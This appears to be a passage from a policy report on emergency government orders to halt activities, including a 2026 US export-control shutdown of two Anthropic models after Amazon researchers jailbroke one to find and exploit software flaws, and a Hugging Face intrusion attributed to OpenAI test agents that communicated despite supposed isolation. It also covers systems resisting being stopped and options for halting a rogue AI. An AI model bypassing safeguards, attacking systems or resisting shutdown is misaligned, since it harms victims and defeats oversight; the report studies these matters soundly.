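The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has used its emergency power far more often. A federal law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules, and Schedule I has the strictest controls. Adding a drug permanently requires a scientific evaluation by the health department, a review of eight factors and an opportunity for a hearing. When Congress considered the problem in the early 1980s, the process typically took 6 to 12 months, long enough for underground chemists to sell a new drug legally and then replace it with another. In 1984 Congress created a shorter procedure called temporary scheduling, which works as follows:

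1. The DEA identifies a substance that is not on any schedule and is not an approved medicine. It considers only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, the extent of abuse and the risk to public health.
2. It publishes a notice of its intention and informs the health department, whose comments it must consider.
3. At least 30 days later, it can publish an order placing the substance in Schedule I. Unlicensed manufacture, sale or possession then becomes a crime.
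4. The order lasts for two years, with a possible third year if permanent scheduling is under way.

The DEA has often kept close to the 30-day minimum between notice and order. It took 43 days for three stimulants sold as "bath salts" in 2011 and 39 days for a whole class of fentanyl-related chemicals in 2017 and 2018, but 97 days for five synthetic versions of cannabis in 2010 and 2011. These figures exclude the time the DEA spent gathering evidence before each notice.

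Dozens of substances have gone through this procedure, and courts have seldom overturned the results. One explanation is that the statute specifically authorizes what the DEA does, so judges don't have to read an old law broadly to cover a new activity. Another is that the statute forbids direct judicial review of a temporary order. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the procedure in the case of a couple convicted of making a stimulant called "Euphoria", partly because a defendant can still challenge the order during a criminal trial. The low rate of reversal is therefore weaker evidence of the orders' quality than it would be if manufacturers could sue at once.

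The procedure failed in one early case. The DEA temporarily banned MDMA, or ecstasy, in 1985, and federal appeals courts later threw out convictions based on the ban because the Attorney General, who held the power under the statute, hadn't properly delegated it to the DEA. He delegated it in 1987, which solved the problem for later drugs.

The people who lose money from a temporary drug ban usually can't organize against it. They tend to be underground manufacturers or small importers, and few of them want to draw official attention to their business. Kratom, a leaf with stimulant and opioid-like effects, was an exception. American shops sold it openly, and many customers used it for pain or to stop taking opioids. On 31 August 2016 the DEA gave notice that it would temporarily ban the leaf's two main active chemicals. Users protested, more than 100,000 people signed a petition, and dozens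 of members of Congress objected. The DEA withdrew the notice on 13 October, after 43 days. A popular AI service would have many more users than kratom and a wealthy company behind it, so the usual success of temporary drug bans is weak evidence of how a ban on one would fare.

A ban can also survive in court but do little to stop the activity it targets. After the DEA banned the first synthetic cannabis chemicals in 2011, manufacturers switched to others, and in May 2013 the DEA had to ban three more. The 2018 fentanyl order covered a whole family of molecules to prevent such substitutions. Congress extended that order several times before making the ban permanent in 2025. A developer could similarly evade an order against a single named AI model by retraining it slightly and releasing it under another name. A ban on a broader class of models would be harder to evade, but it would affect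 more firms and give courts more reason to ask whether Congress had authorized a ban that broad.

### Orders without clear authority

The three agencies had statutes written for emergencies. Presidents and officials sometimes act without such a statute, and two Supreme Court rulings show how risky that is.

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, hours before steelworkers were due to strike. He relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. A district judge ruled against him on 29 April, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the next day. On 2 June, 55 days after the order, the Supreme Court ended the seizure by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

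Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had granted it. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize factories in labour disputes. It had instead allowed presidents to seek an injunction delaying a strike for up to 80 days, but Truman chose not to seek one. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence on later cases. He argued that a president's power is strongest with the support of Congress, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will.

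Truman wanted to keep the mills producing, so his order was closer to mobilization than to prohibition. Governments can therefore face the same legal resistance when they try to mobilize firms by commanding them instead of paying them.

The federal eviction moratorium of 2020 and 2021 was a true prohibition. Congress's temporary ban on evictions from properties with federal support expired on 24 July 2020. On 4 September, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed a broader ban covering most tenants who couldn't pay their rent. CDC argued that evicted people would move into crowded homes and spread the virus. It relied on a 1944 law that allows measures necessary to stop disease from spreading between states. Congress extended the ban for one month, and CDC then extended it several times on its own.

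A federal judge ruled on 5 May 2021 that CDC had exceeded its authority by banning evictions, but she suspended her ruling during the appeal. On 29 June the Supreme Court left the ban in place by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the ban unlawful but cast the deciding vote to keep it because it was due to end in a month. He warned that any extension would need a new law, which Congress didn't pass. The ban expired on 31 July, and on 3 August CDC issued another for counties with high rates of infection.

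The Court ended the new ban on 26 August, by six votes to three, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The 1944 law gives examples of what officials may do, such as fumigating buildings and destroying infected animals. The majority thought those measures dealt directly with disease, while evictions were only indirectly linked to infection. It could see almost no limit to the law's powers under CDC's reading. The majority also said it expected Congress to grant a power this large in clear words, and this requirement became the basis of the ruling against OSHA less than five months later. An AI company could make the same argument against an order based on an old statute that does not mention AI.

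CDC's second order resembles the second drilling moratorium that the Interior Department issued after the *Hornbeck* ruling, but a better explanation could not make up for CDC's lack of authority.

Even so, the eviction ban lasted almost a year from CDC's first order to the Supreme Court's ruling, with a gap of a few days. An unlawful order can thus achieve most of its purpose before a court ends it, if judges leave it in force during the appeal. President Biden acknowledged in August 2021 that most of the legal scholars consulted doubted the new ban would survive, but said the litigation would probably allow more time to get rent money to tenants. By contrast, a court suspended the vaccine-or-test rule after one day. An official considering a legally doubtful order can't know in advance whether judges will suspend it that quickly.

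### What the counts leave out

Records like these show how often officials used a power and how often the orders survived. Like the famous cases, they leave out orders that officials decided not to issue. In 2006, two unions asked OSHA for an emergency standard on diacetyl, a butter flavouring for popcorn that researchers had linked to serious lung disease, but OSHA never issued one. Its officials later told government auditors that food companies had begun to remove the chemical, which made an emergency rule harder to justify as necessary. OSHA also refused when unions asked for an emergency standard on Covid in 2020, and neither decision appears in the table of eleven.

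These gaps could bias the survival rate in either direction. If officials act only when their evidence is very strong, an average order would do worse than the record suggests. If they save the power for desperate political situations, an average order might do better. A defeat in court can also prevent later orders, as the long pauses after the asbestos and dinoseb cases suggest, and a count of rulings doesn't include that effect.

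No published study seems to have compared how emergency spending and emergency restrictions fare across many uses. Such a study would need to count failed purchases as well as blocked orders, and measure delay the same way for both. The eviction ban allows a rough comparison within one crisis, because Congress also approved about $46.5 billion to help tenants pay their rent. The first $25 billion became law in December 2020 and the rest in March 2021. By the end of July 2021, state and local programmes had paid out only about $5.1 billion, or 11 percent, whereas the ban had protected tenants from its first day. But the programmes kept paying after the Supreme Court ended the ban, and the payments gave landlords much less reason to sue.

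## Government orders to stop AI systems, 2023 to 2026

Governments have issued too few orders to stop AI systems to support a count like the one of emergency drug bans. In June 2026 the United States took one company's newest models off the market, and in 2023 Italy did something similar to ChatGPT. The rest of the record is mostly requests, lawsuits and contract disputes.

The American case began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organizations that would use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic gave it stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests for potentially harmful help.

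On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

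### From the warning to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call scheduled for another purpose, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) puts Amazon's call on Thursday night and adds that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. The warning may have been less accidental than the first account suggests, since *How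 a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

So officials seem to have heard of this jailbreak about a day before the order, but they had worried about the model for longer. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, that would get Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China.

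But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of the planned release and heard no objection. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* reports a stronger claim from Anthropic's side, that Fable had passed the government's pre-release testing and been approved.

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation (S&P Global, 2026). If he is right, the order time is longer than a day, and nobody outside the government knows what date to measure it from.

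Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Axios' source, they called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they didn't explain. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counts the 90 minutes from the letter instead. The Axios sequence is more likely, because Herrera and Nolan also put the ultimatum first, and a deadline 90 minutes after the letter would have passed at 6:51 pm, about three hours before the models went offline.

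| Measured from | Measured to | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First release of a Mythos model, April | Order | About two months |
| Release of Fable 5, 9 June | Order | 3 days |
| Amazon's warning, 11 June | Order | About a day |
| Order, 5:21 pm on 12 June | Both models offline | Under 5 hours |
| Order | First exemptions, 26 June | 14 days |
| Order | Withdrawal of the controls, 30 June | 18 days |

This is faster, counting from Amazon's warning, than the American grounding of the 737 MAX, which came three days after the second crash. Few people had to agree to the decision. Officials made it and President Trump approved it, according to a Wall Street Journal account in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

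### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the department sends privately to notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect without public comment. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that such a letter doesn't need their formal approval.

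Bloomberg, not the government, published the letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

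The second power is a poor fit for the order. Lutnick had applied a rule about hostile intelligence services to every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign engineers. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, he didn't mention cybersecurity in the letter. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on it.

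A more basic problem is that using a model may not count as exporting it. When somebody in Canada asks Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer, but the model weights stay on a server. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

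American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Commerce could argue that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it, because a user could ask it a huge number of questions and train a rival model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the department's own rules offer a poor precedent for this argument. The rules don't treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as an export of this kind, even though programmers can sometimes, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

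Another argument is based on the model's output. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this arguably covers instructions for a cyberattack. But Lutnick required a licence for the models as a whole, and most requests to AI models have nothing to do with cyberattacks.

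Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Their views are closer than these quotes suggest, because Rozenshtein was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and he thought a control on the weights would be easy to defend but a ban on all remote use would be much harder. Bullock also raised a free speech objection, since courts have treated published computer code as protected expression.

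Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Courts had blocked the eviction ban and the vaccine-or-test rule on the same ground. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so there was little left for a judge to block.

### Why Anthropic obeyed an order it rejected

Anthropic had already refused an informal request to withdraw the model. It changed its position because Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties in the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it disagreed with the legal directive but was complying with it.

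The order applied only to foreigners, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time. Cutting off all users was the only way to be sure of complying, so American customers lost a product that the government hadn't forbidden them to use. A bank that already has copies of its customers' passports might have cut off far fewer people.

Defying the order outright was also awkward for the company because it has said publicly that governments should be able to block unsafe AI releases through a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts. It objected that this order did not meet that standard.

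Money probably mattered too. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to want a quick settlement. It called the affair a "misunderstanding" and sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so it was willing to sue the government, but it seems to have judged that talking would bring Fable back sooner.

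### Critics and defenders

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak unlocked no special capability. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic was assessing its own product, so its tests aren't neutral. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with what the researchers had found. In her view, the researchers had asked questions that are routine for people who defend software professionally.

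David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access while it looked into the problem.

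Sacks's case is stronger than the test results suggest. On Friday afternoon no official could know whether a method that had found easy flaws would also find hard ones, whereas Anthropic later had two weeks to check. The FAA also acted on a possibility when it grounded the 737 MAX, but two of the planes had already crashed, while the Commerce Department had no known victim. Nolan mentions a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the jailbreak, though Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had.

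Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no AI developer knows how to make. Anthropic warned that this standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

Others suspected a grudge. Dean Ball, who briefly worked in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether it was a legal attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery", according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). The administration was already in a bitter dispute with the company over military contracts, though Sacks denied any connection. An official told Axios that other models didn't need controls because none had reached the level of Mythos. A court might have asked for evidence of that. Four members of Congress, two from each party, did ask for it, and they also asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department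 on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether officials had evaluated every model against the same standard.

Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, had little sympathy for Anthropic, which had spent months advertising how dangerous Mythos was. If you describe your product as a munition, he wrote, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

People abroad worried less about whether the order was justified than about Washington's power to cut off their access to AI. The British politician Al Carns said that hospitals and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it was shut off. Several French and British politicians concluded that their countries needed AI that Washington couldn't shut off. If they follow through, the next order of this kind would affect fewer users.

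### How the order ended

The first talks in Washington had ended without agreement by Tuesday 16 June. Ten days later, Lutnick wrote again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic could also use it.

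The model with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because officials knew exactly who would be using it.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did consider the old safeguards that strong, it's hard to see why the models had to be off for so long.

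Anthropic also promised to look for security risks in its models and deal with them, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (iTnews, *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*).

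Perez found that AI governance lacked stops that end with a proven repair. Fable's return comes fairly close to that, since it followed a new safeguard that a public body tested. However, while airlines could read the FAA's requirements for returning the 737 MAX to service, the members of Congress had to ask Lutnick what would end his order. Even after the order was lifted, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied him.

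### What the shutdown did not test

The June order is good evidence that the American government can get a hosted AI product withdrawn within hours. A hosted product runs on servers that the company controls or rents, so the company can end everyone's access at once. The withdrawal was easier because Anthropic had older models ready, including Claude Opus 4.8, and because Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it.

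The order concerned who could use two finished models. Its reported terms did not stop Anthropic from training the next one, so the case provides very little evidence about halting a training run, the power Yudkowsky and Soares most want governments to have. People outside the company also can't easily see whether a training run has stopped, whereas they can tell when a chatbot has gone offline.

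The order also left most use inside the company unaffected. Foreign employees lost access for two weeks, but American employees could legally keep using the system. This may have made the problem harder to fix because, as Rozenshtein points out, a control that covers foreign staff can shut out some of the researchers who would fix it.

Anthropic hadn't published either model's weights, and there was no sign that anybody had stolen them. The events of 12 June showed that the servers running a hosted model are a chokepoint. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls only work where there are physical chokepoints, and that software has none. That is too strong for hosted models, but it looks right for weights that have already spread to other people's machines.

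The government also had to deal with only one firm. Anthropic's rivals lost nothing when Fable went offline, and some presumably gained customers. The government therefore avoided the weakest-link problem of getting several rivals to stop together. Girnus recalled that American attempts in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption, which many people could write and copy, generally failed.

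Finally, Anthropic didn't sue. The executive branch imposed the order, negotiated over it and ended it, so the order lasted 18 days because the talks took that long. We don't know how long it would have lasted if a company had immediately challenged it in court. A law written for the purpose, such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, might hold up better in court than an old export rule.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

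Italy had stopped ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, three years earlier, for quite different reasons. On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. On 30 March the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for training its models on personal data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day.

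The authority issued its order 10 days after the bug and four months after ChatGPT's release. European data protection law already gave it the power to limit a company's use of personal data immediately. In April it published the conditions OpenAI had to meet to get the limit lifted, such as explaining how it used people's data and letting them object. OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on 28 April, about four weeks after switching it off.

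An Italian developer could therefore read in April 2023 what conditions would bring ChatGPT back, but users in June 2026 couldn't do the same for Fable. The Italian order was also easier to apply narrowly, because a company can roughly tell what country a user is in but usually can't tell the user's nationality.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT was also easier to evade. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose in Italy. Although the authority was worried about how OpenAI had trained its models, the order didn't undo any training, and the same model remained available in France.

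### Requests, contracts and electricity

After the Fable order, the White House asked OpenAI to initially limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed without being ordered to. The company said that it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

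Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had turned down a similar request. OpenAI's position was easier because it only had to delay a launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw something people were already using. But OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic.

An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that the order explicitly avoided licensing. After the Fable letter, one person familiar with events called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Kessler nearly agreed when he told the House committee that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path. A request backed by such a threat can be quicker than an order, and it gives a company no document to challenge in court.

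The Pentagon tried to use its money as leverage to get a contract that would let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to rule out their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In early March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which no American business had been labelled before. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the military.

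Anthropic sued, and two courts ruled differently. On 26 March a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction because she thought the government was probably punishing the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute. It gave more weight to the military's choice of suppliers during a conflict than to one company's financial losses. That part of the blacklist was still in force when the Fable order arrived. The blacklist cost Anthropic some business, but the company kept selling to everybody else and kept its conditions.

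Florida has gone through the courts from the start, filing a motion for an injunction against OpenAI. Getting an order this way takes longer, but OpenAI can respond to the evidence before any order is issued, which Anthropic could not do. If the judge grants the injunction, it will already have held up against one round of argument.

In August 2026, Texas paused approvals for data centres to connect to the state's grid. A pause like this slows the growth of computing power in one state, but developers can build in another. Like the equipment limits on gold mines before Order L-208, it doesn't stop sites that are already running.

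### The Hugging Face intrusion

No government was in a position to stop the AI attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, in July 2026. Intruders broke into the company's systems from 11 to 13 July, and its own defences stopped them. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities.

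METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

A stop order has to be addressed to a specific company, and for a week after the intrusion ended, no official could have known which one, even with an ideal statute and an order ready to sign. The Fable order would also have been the wrong kind of order, because it restricted customers, and these agents were working inside the company that made them.

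Hugging Face could act at once because it only had to protect its own machines, which required no legal authority and no proof of who the attacker was. But it had no control over the agents, which could in principle have attacked another target until OpenAI moved to contain them.

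## Incident data and technical studies: whether a running AI system can be stopped

Hugging Face and OpenAI eventually dealt with the agents behind the July 2026 attack, but most of the harmful AI systems on public record are not stopped. Perez found this by studying the AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Its incidents are alleged harms or near misses that would not have happened without an AI system, ranging from fatal car crashes to fake videos.

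The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, when Perez took his copy, so the Fable order and the Hugging Face attack came too late to be in it. He used 80 incidents to develop a set of coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then applied the rules to the other 1,400. Each model read a summary and up to eight reports per incident, without seeing the other's answers, and decided three things:

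1. whether the AI system was central to the harm
2. what stopped the system, if anything did
3. whether somebody could have stopped it and, if nobody had the means, whether a technology or a legal power was missing

When the models disagreed, Perez either decided the case himself or applied rules he had registered before he settled the full set. He drew on disagreements he had already seen in a preview of 200 incidents to write those rules.

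The first question excluded 187 incidents, leaving 1,213. In 972, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as Microsoft's 2016 decision to take its chatbot Tay offline within a day because it was producing racist messages. Another 58 were administrative or executive orders, and 41 were court orders, including one that halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 were stopped by a technical cutoff inside the system, which is what most people probably imagine when they hear "kill switch". Officials and courts together stopped 99 systems, about 8 percent of the 1,213.

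It isn't always clear what counts as a "stop". Perez doesn't count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete. He recorded no stop when a Californian shopping mall docked its security robots within days of one running into a small child in 2016. But he did record one when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Both decisions came after the injury and prevented further ones, so it's hard to see why only Uber's counts.

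The totals also don't measure speed. The 58 orders include the grounding of the 737 MAX, which came only after a second crash.

### Missing authority and missing technology

In 340 of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped, somebody had a usable way to stop it and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the power or technology to carry it out. Perez found no incident in which stopping the system was impossible even in principle.

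In 506 of the 632 cases, or 80 percent, the obstacle to stopping the system was a lack of legal or institutional authority. One example is COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented errors and racial disparities, and switching it off would have been easy, but no institution had the job of suspending it. In the other 126 cases, stopping the system would have required inventing or building something. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky and drove under it, killing the Tesla's driver. Legal authority to stop the car would not have helped in the few seconds before the crash.

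The overall figure hides very large differences between kinds of harm and kinds of system.

| Group | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
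| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The technology to stop the system was missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving agentic systems, a term that covers self-driving cars as well as AI agents. This suggests that a government with strong legal powers could still be unable to stop the systems that worry people most.

But only 6 of those 30 cases involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. A self-driving car usually needs a better way to notice a hazard in time, whereas the difficulty with a software agent may be finding all its copies. So the figure of 30 out of 35 is weak evidence about agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Perez also treats this breakdown as exploratory because he hadn't planned it in advance.

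Agentic systems were nevertheless stopped more often, in 32 percent of incidents compared with 18 percent for non-agentic systems. Perez can't tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous. He found only two systems that resisted being stopped: a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers in 2025 after its operators first tried to correct it.

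### How reliable the coding is

The two models agreed in 91 percent of incidents on whether the AI system was central, in 80 percent on what stopped it, and in 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Some of this agreement is luck. "No stop" is the right answer so often that two careless coders would frequently both choose it. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

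A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three values were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. On the question of what stopped the system, a kappa of 0.46 implies that chance alone would have produced about 63 percent agreement. The models exceeded that by 17 percentage points, out of a possible 37. Perez notes that kappa tends to look low when one answer dominates, as it does here.

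Two models can agree on how to code an incident and still be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, choosing difficult or serious ones, and changed the coding in five.

The finding that most systems were never stopped holds up fairly well despite these doubts. The share without a stop was 83 percent among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. Across the whole set, the share rose from 80 to 86 percent when Perez settled the contested cases the opposite way.

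The finding about missing authority is weaker. The coding rules automatically treated deepfakes and similar AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, because Perez thinks the main thing missing is a duty to remove such content and a remedy that works across borders. Someone who thinks the main problem is that platforms can't reliably detect this content would classify many of the same cases as technical.

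Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases and Codex in 322. Perez tested its influence by reversing the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement. The legal share fell from 80 percent to 77 if he counted those cases as stops that were available but unused, or to 68 if he counted them as technical. That test leaves out the cases in which both models had followed the rule without disagreeing. Both cited it in 249 of the legal cases, and if all of those were really technical, the legal share would be

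(506 − 249) / 632 ≈ 41%.

This assumption is extreme, since the models might have called many of them legal even without the rule. But it shows that the choice of rule could determine whether authority or technology appears to be the bigger problem.

The database is also a collection of failures. If a company quietly switches off a dangerous model before anyone gets hurt, reporters are unlikely to hear about it. The database does include near misses, but nobody knows how many. Public harms such as deepfakes are also easier to report than hidden ones. The 80 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people would fail to stop a dangerous AI system in a crisis.

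### What an emergency shutdown needs

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list the measures a government would need to stop AI systems that do not yet exist, and grade how ready the technology is. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, and they want governments to be able to impose a halt. Three of the capacities the paper describes matter particularly in an emergency.

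Officials must first know where the chips are, because they can't inspect or switch off chips they can't find. They then need to monitor what the chips are doing. Otherwise, to stop one forbidden training run, they may have to cut power to a whole data centre, including the parts that serve hospitals. Finally, they need to limit the spread of model weights, since an order to the developer doesn't cover copies held by others.

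| Capacity | No technical obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Moving chips into a few registered data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Monitoring computing use | Controls at the data centre, such as kill switches for chips | Deciding which data centres to monitor | Monitoring by software or by features built into chips |
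| Limiting the spread of weights | Restricting who can use a model, limiting publication of weights | Protecting weights from theft | Models that run only on particular hardware |

These grades are preliminary judgements about technology alone. Inspecting a data centre requires no new technology, but a company may deny inspectors access to the site, or a foreign government may keep them out of the country.

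In an emergency, investigators would first have to trace the dangerous system to particular machines, perhaps through its internet address. Meanwhile, cloud companies, banks and online job platforms could check that new customers are human, which would make it harder for the system to rent computers or earn money. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a system running only in data centres, but they aren't sure anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers.

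The Conficker worm gives some idea of the difficulty, although it was ordinary malicious software and not AI. It began spreading in November 2008, and containing it took voluntary cooperation among antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organizations that manage web addresses. Perez quotes a participant who said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". An AI system that could find new hiding places for itself would presumably be harder to contain.

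*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what a government might try if a dangerous AI system had already spread around the world. The three options are setting off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which could release an electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics over a wide area, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialized AI systems to fight the rogue one. Vermeer chose measures that one state could in principle carry out quickly and alone. The first two would also disable much of what the government was trying to protect, and the pulse might not disable data centres shielded against it.

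### How governments could lose the option to halt AI

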